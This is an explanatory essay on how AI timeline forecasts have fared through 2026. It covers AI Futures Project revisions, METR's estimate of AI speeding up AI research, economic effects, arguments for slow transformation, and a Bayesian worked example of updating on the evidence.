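The most closely watched revisions come from the AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* has AI automate AI research and then quickly advance to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure the group later raised to 75 percent. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers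 had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They mean an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that such an AI would arrive before 2029.

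### How have recent AI forecasts scored?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. The first five rows of the table cover tests of AI systems.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
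| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Even though half of these people expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030, the group underestimated revenue by almost half. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains part of the error. But if they had known the correct figure, $6.4 billion, and expected it to triple, they would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

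The people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the next year's test results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Accuracy on such forecasts therefore does not show who is right about the next decade.

Forecasts for 2026 more clearly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they promised something in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

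Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem until about 2054, but it solved one in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

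Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has some stake in the verdict, though he also judges his own forecasts too slow. AI adoption has exceeded forecasts by less than AI revenue has. At the end of 2025, people used AI for 5.7 percent of work tasks, which is still a small share but more than the 4 percent most forecasters had expected.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

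Unlike a fusion reactor, an AI system might help to design its successor. If AI does more and more of the research that improves AI, progress could accelerate in a way that it did for no stalled technology. I. J. Good forecast an "explosion" of this kind in 1959.

The strongest evidence for such a speed-up comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic gave it access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The tests mostly had clear goals and checkable results, unlike much real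 research.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed by October 2026. Lifland and colleagues estimate that progress is therefore about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, which fits a simple calculation:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Under their most aggressive model, the chance of this much acceleration by November 2026 had been less than 4 percent. The 80 percent figure is explicitly a guess, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

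Google DeepMind's October report, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

AI can write most of a research project's code without speeding up the project much. Suppose programming takes 30 percent of the project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project still needs 73 percent of the original time (0.7 + 0.03), so it moves only about 1.4 times as fast. To double the overall pace, AI would also have to help with choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results.

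The two companies may differ, or they may be measuring different things. DeepMind's position also seems to be changing. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The evidence for some acceleration is now good, but the claim that it will continue until AI needs no human researchers is still a forecast.

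Lifland and colleagues support that forecast with several methods, which give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so their agreement adds less support than it would if they were independent. If one company's numbers are misleading, all of those methods will be wrong. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes other people who revised their views in response to the same METR report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030.

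### Has the economy changed?

The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had so far raised US economic output by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Those gains come from spending on AI, not from the work AI does. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

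AI has passed the demonstration and product stages and is spreading quickly, but it has not transformed the economy. Todd agrees that it has had no large effect on output or employment, and points out that most forecasters had not expected one yet. Electricity was also slow to raise factory productivity, so weak figures in 2026 do not show that AI will never matter. A forecast of transformation within two or three years is harder to defend, because AI would have to change the economy far faster than electricity did.

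### The best case on each side

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* makes the strongest case for a slow transformation. They accept that AI methods may improve quickly, but argue that people and organisations limit how fast society can use them. A hospital, for example, has to learn where a system fails, change its staff's jobs and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Waymo's cars drove well for years before they could safely carry the public without a driver. This argument explains why AI can beat forecasts on tests and revenue while barely affecting productivity. It is weaker if AI can do much of the work of adoption itself, or if new companies built around AI replace old ones that cannot adapt.

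Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, make a more quantitative case. They consider AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, on a large scale and at or below the cost of human labor. They list ten conditions for such AI to exist by 2043 and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are met.

| Condition | Probability |
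|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
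| Depressions do not derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer. But they say they allowed for alternative routes and raised some probabilities because a world close to success would invest more in chips and power.

Events since 2023 mostly concern the two conditions about algorithms and learning. Even if both were certain, the estimate would rise only to 1.7 percent, because it depends much more on cost, robots, chip production and politics. The last five conditions alone multiply to 38 percent, so even someone with no technical doubts would think transformative AI by 2043 unlikely. That seems too pessimistic, since a war or a new law might delay AI by a few years without pushing it past 2043. The figures also make little allowance for AI that helps to design cheaper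 chips and better robots.

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of DeepMind's founders, are making less demanding forecasts, which could come true without cheap robots or a transformed economy. In November 2026 Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at a provisional 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. In October The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Hassabis expected AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years.

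Their best argument is that, unlike Drexler, they can already test systems that do much of what they predict. Both men have spent their careers building AI, which gives them knowledge that outsiders lack but also a reason to believe it will succeed. Even if both are right about AGI, transformation could still take decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule combines a base rate with evidence about a particular case:

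new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

A skeptic might start by giving the claim that transformative AI will arrive by a certain date a 14 percent chance, the lowest success rate among the studies of old forecasts. That is odds of 14 to 86. If the evidence of 2026 is five times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 70 to 86, and the probability is 70 ÷ 156, or about 45 percent.

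The factor of five is an assumption, and nobody has measured it. It could mean, for example, that progress this fast would happen 75 percent of the time if transformative AI were near and 15 percent of the time if it were not. A skeptic could reply that fields often advance quickly and then stall, as fusion did after raising its triple product 10,000-fold. If such progress would happen 50 percent of the time even if transformative AI were not near, the factor would be only 1.5.

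The 14 percent figure is also debatable. It comes from forecasts made more than ten years ahead, and the same study found success rates of at least 38 percent at shorter horizons. Those higher rates are more relevant to the dates Legg and Hassabis predict, though most of those forecasts concerned much smaller changes than transformative AI.

| Factor | Starting from 14% | Starting from 38% |
|---|---|---|
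| 1 (the evidence is irrelevant) | 14% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 48% |
| 5 | 45% | 75% |
| 20 | 77% | 92% |

People can look up a base rate, even if they disagree about which to use, but they have no such record for the factor, which can move the answer from 14 to 77 percent. Those who expect transformation soon and those who expect it to take decades mostly disagree about how surprising the events of 2026 would be if transformation were still far away.

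Test scores, revenue and METR's estimate all reflect the same few families of models, so they don't each justify a separate factor of five. Treating even two of them as independent would multiply the odds by 25 and raise the probability from 14 percent to 80 percent.

### If the date passes

A missed date would not show that AI poses no risk. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a 40 percent chance of arriving later and a 10 percent chance of never arriving. If it has not arrived when 2028 begins, the chance of a later arrival rises to 80 percent (0.4 ÷ 0.5) and the chance that it never arrives rises to 20 percent. People should then put less trust in anyone who had been sure of 2027, but they would have learned almost nothing about whether such an AI would be safe.

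*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares the problem to military planning, in which officials prepare for a serious contingency without first agreeing on how likely it is. It recommends that governments decide in advance which events would make them revise their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.
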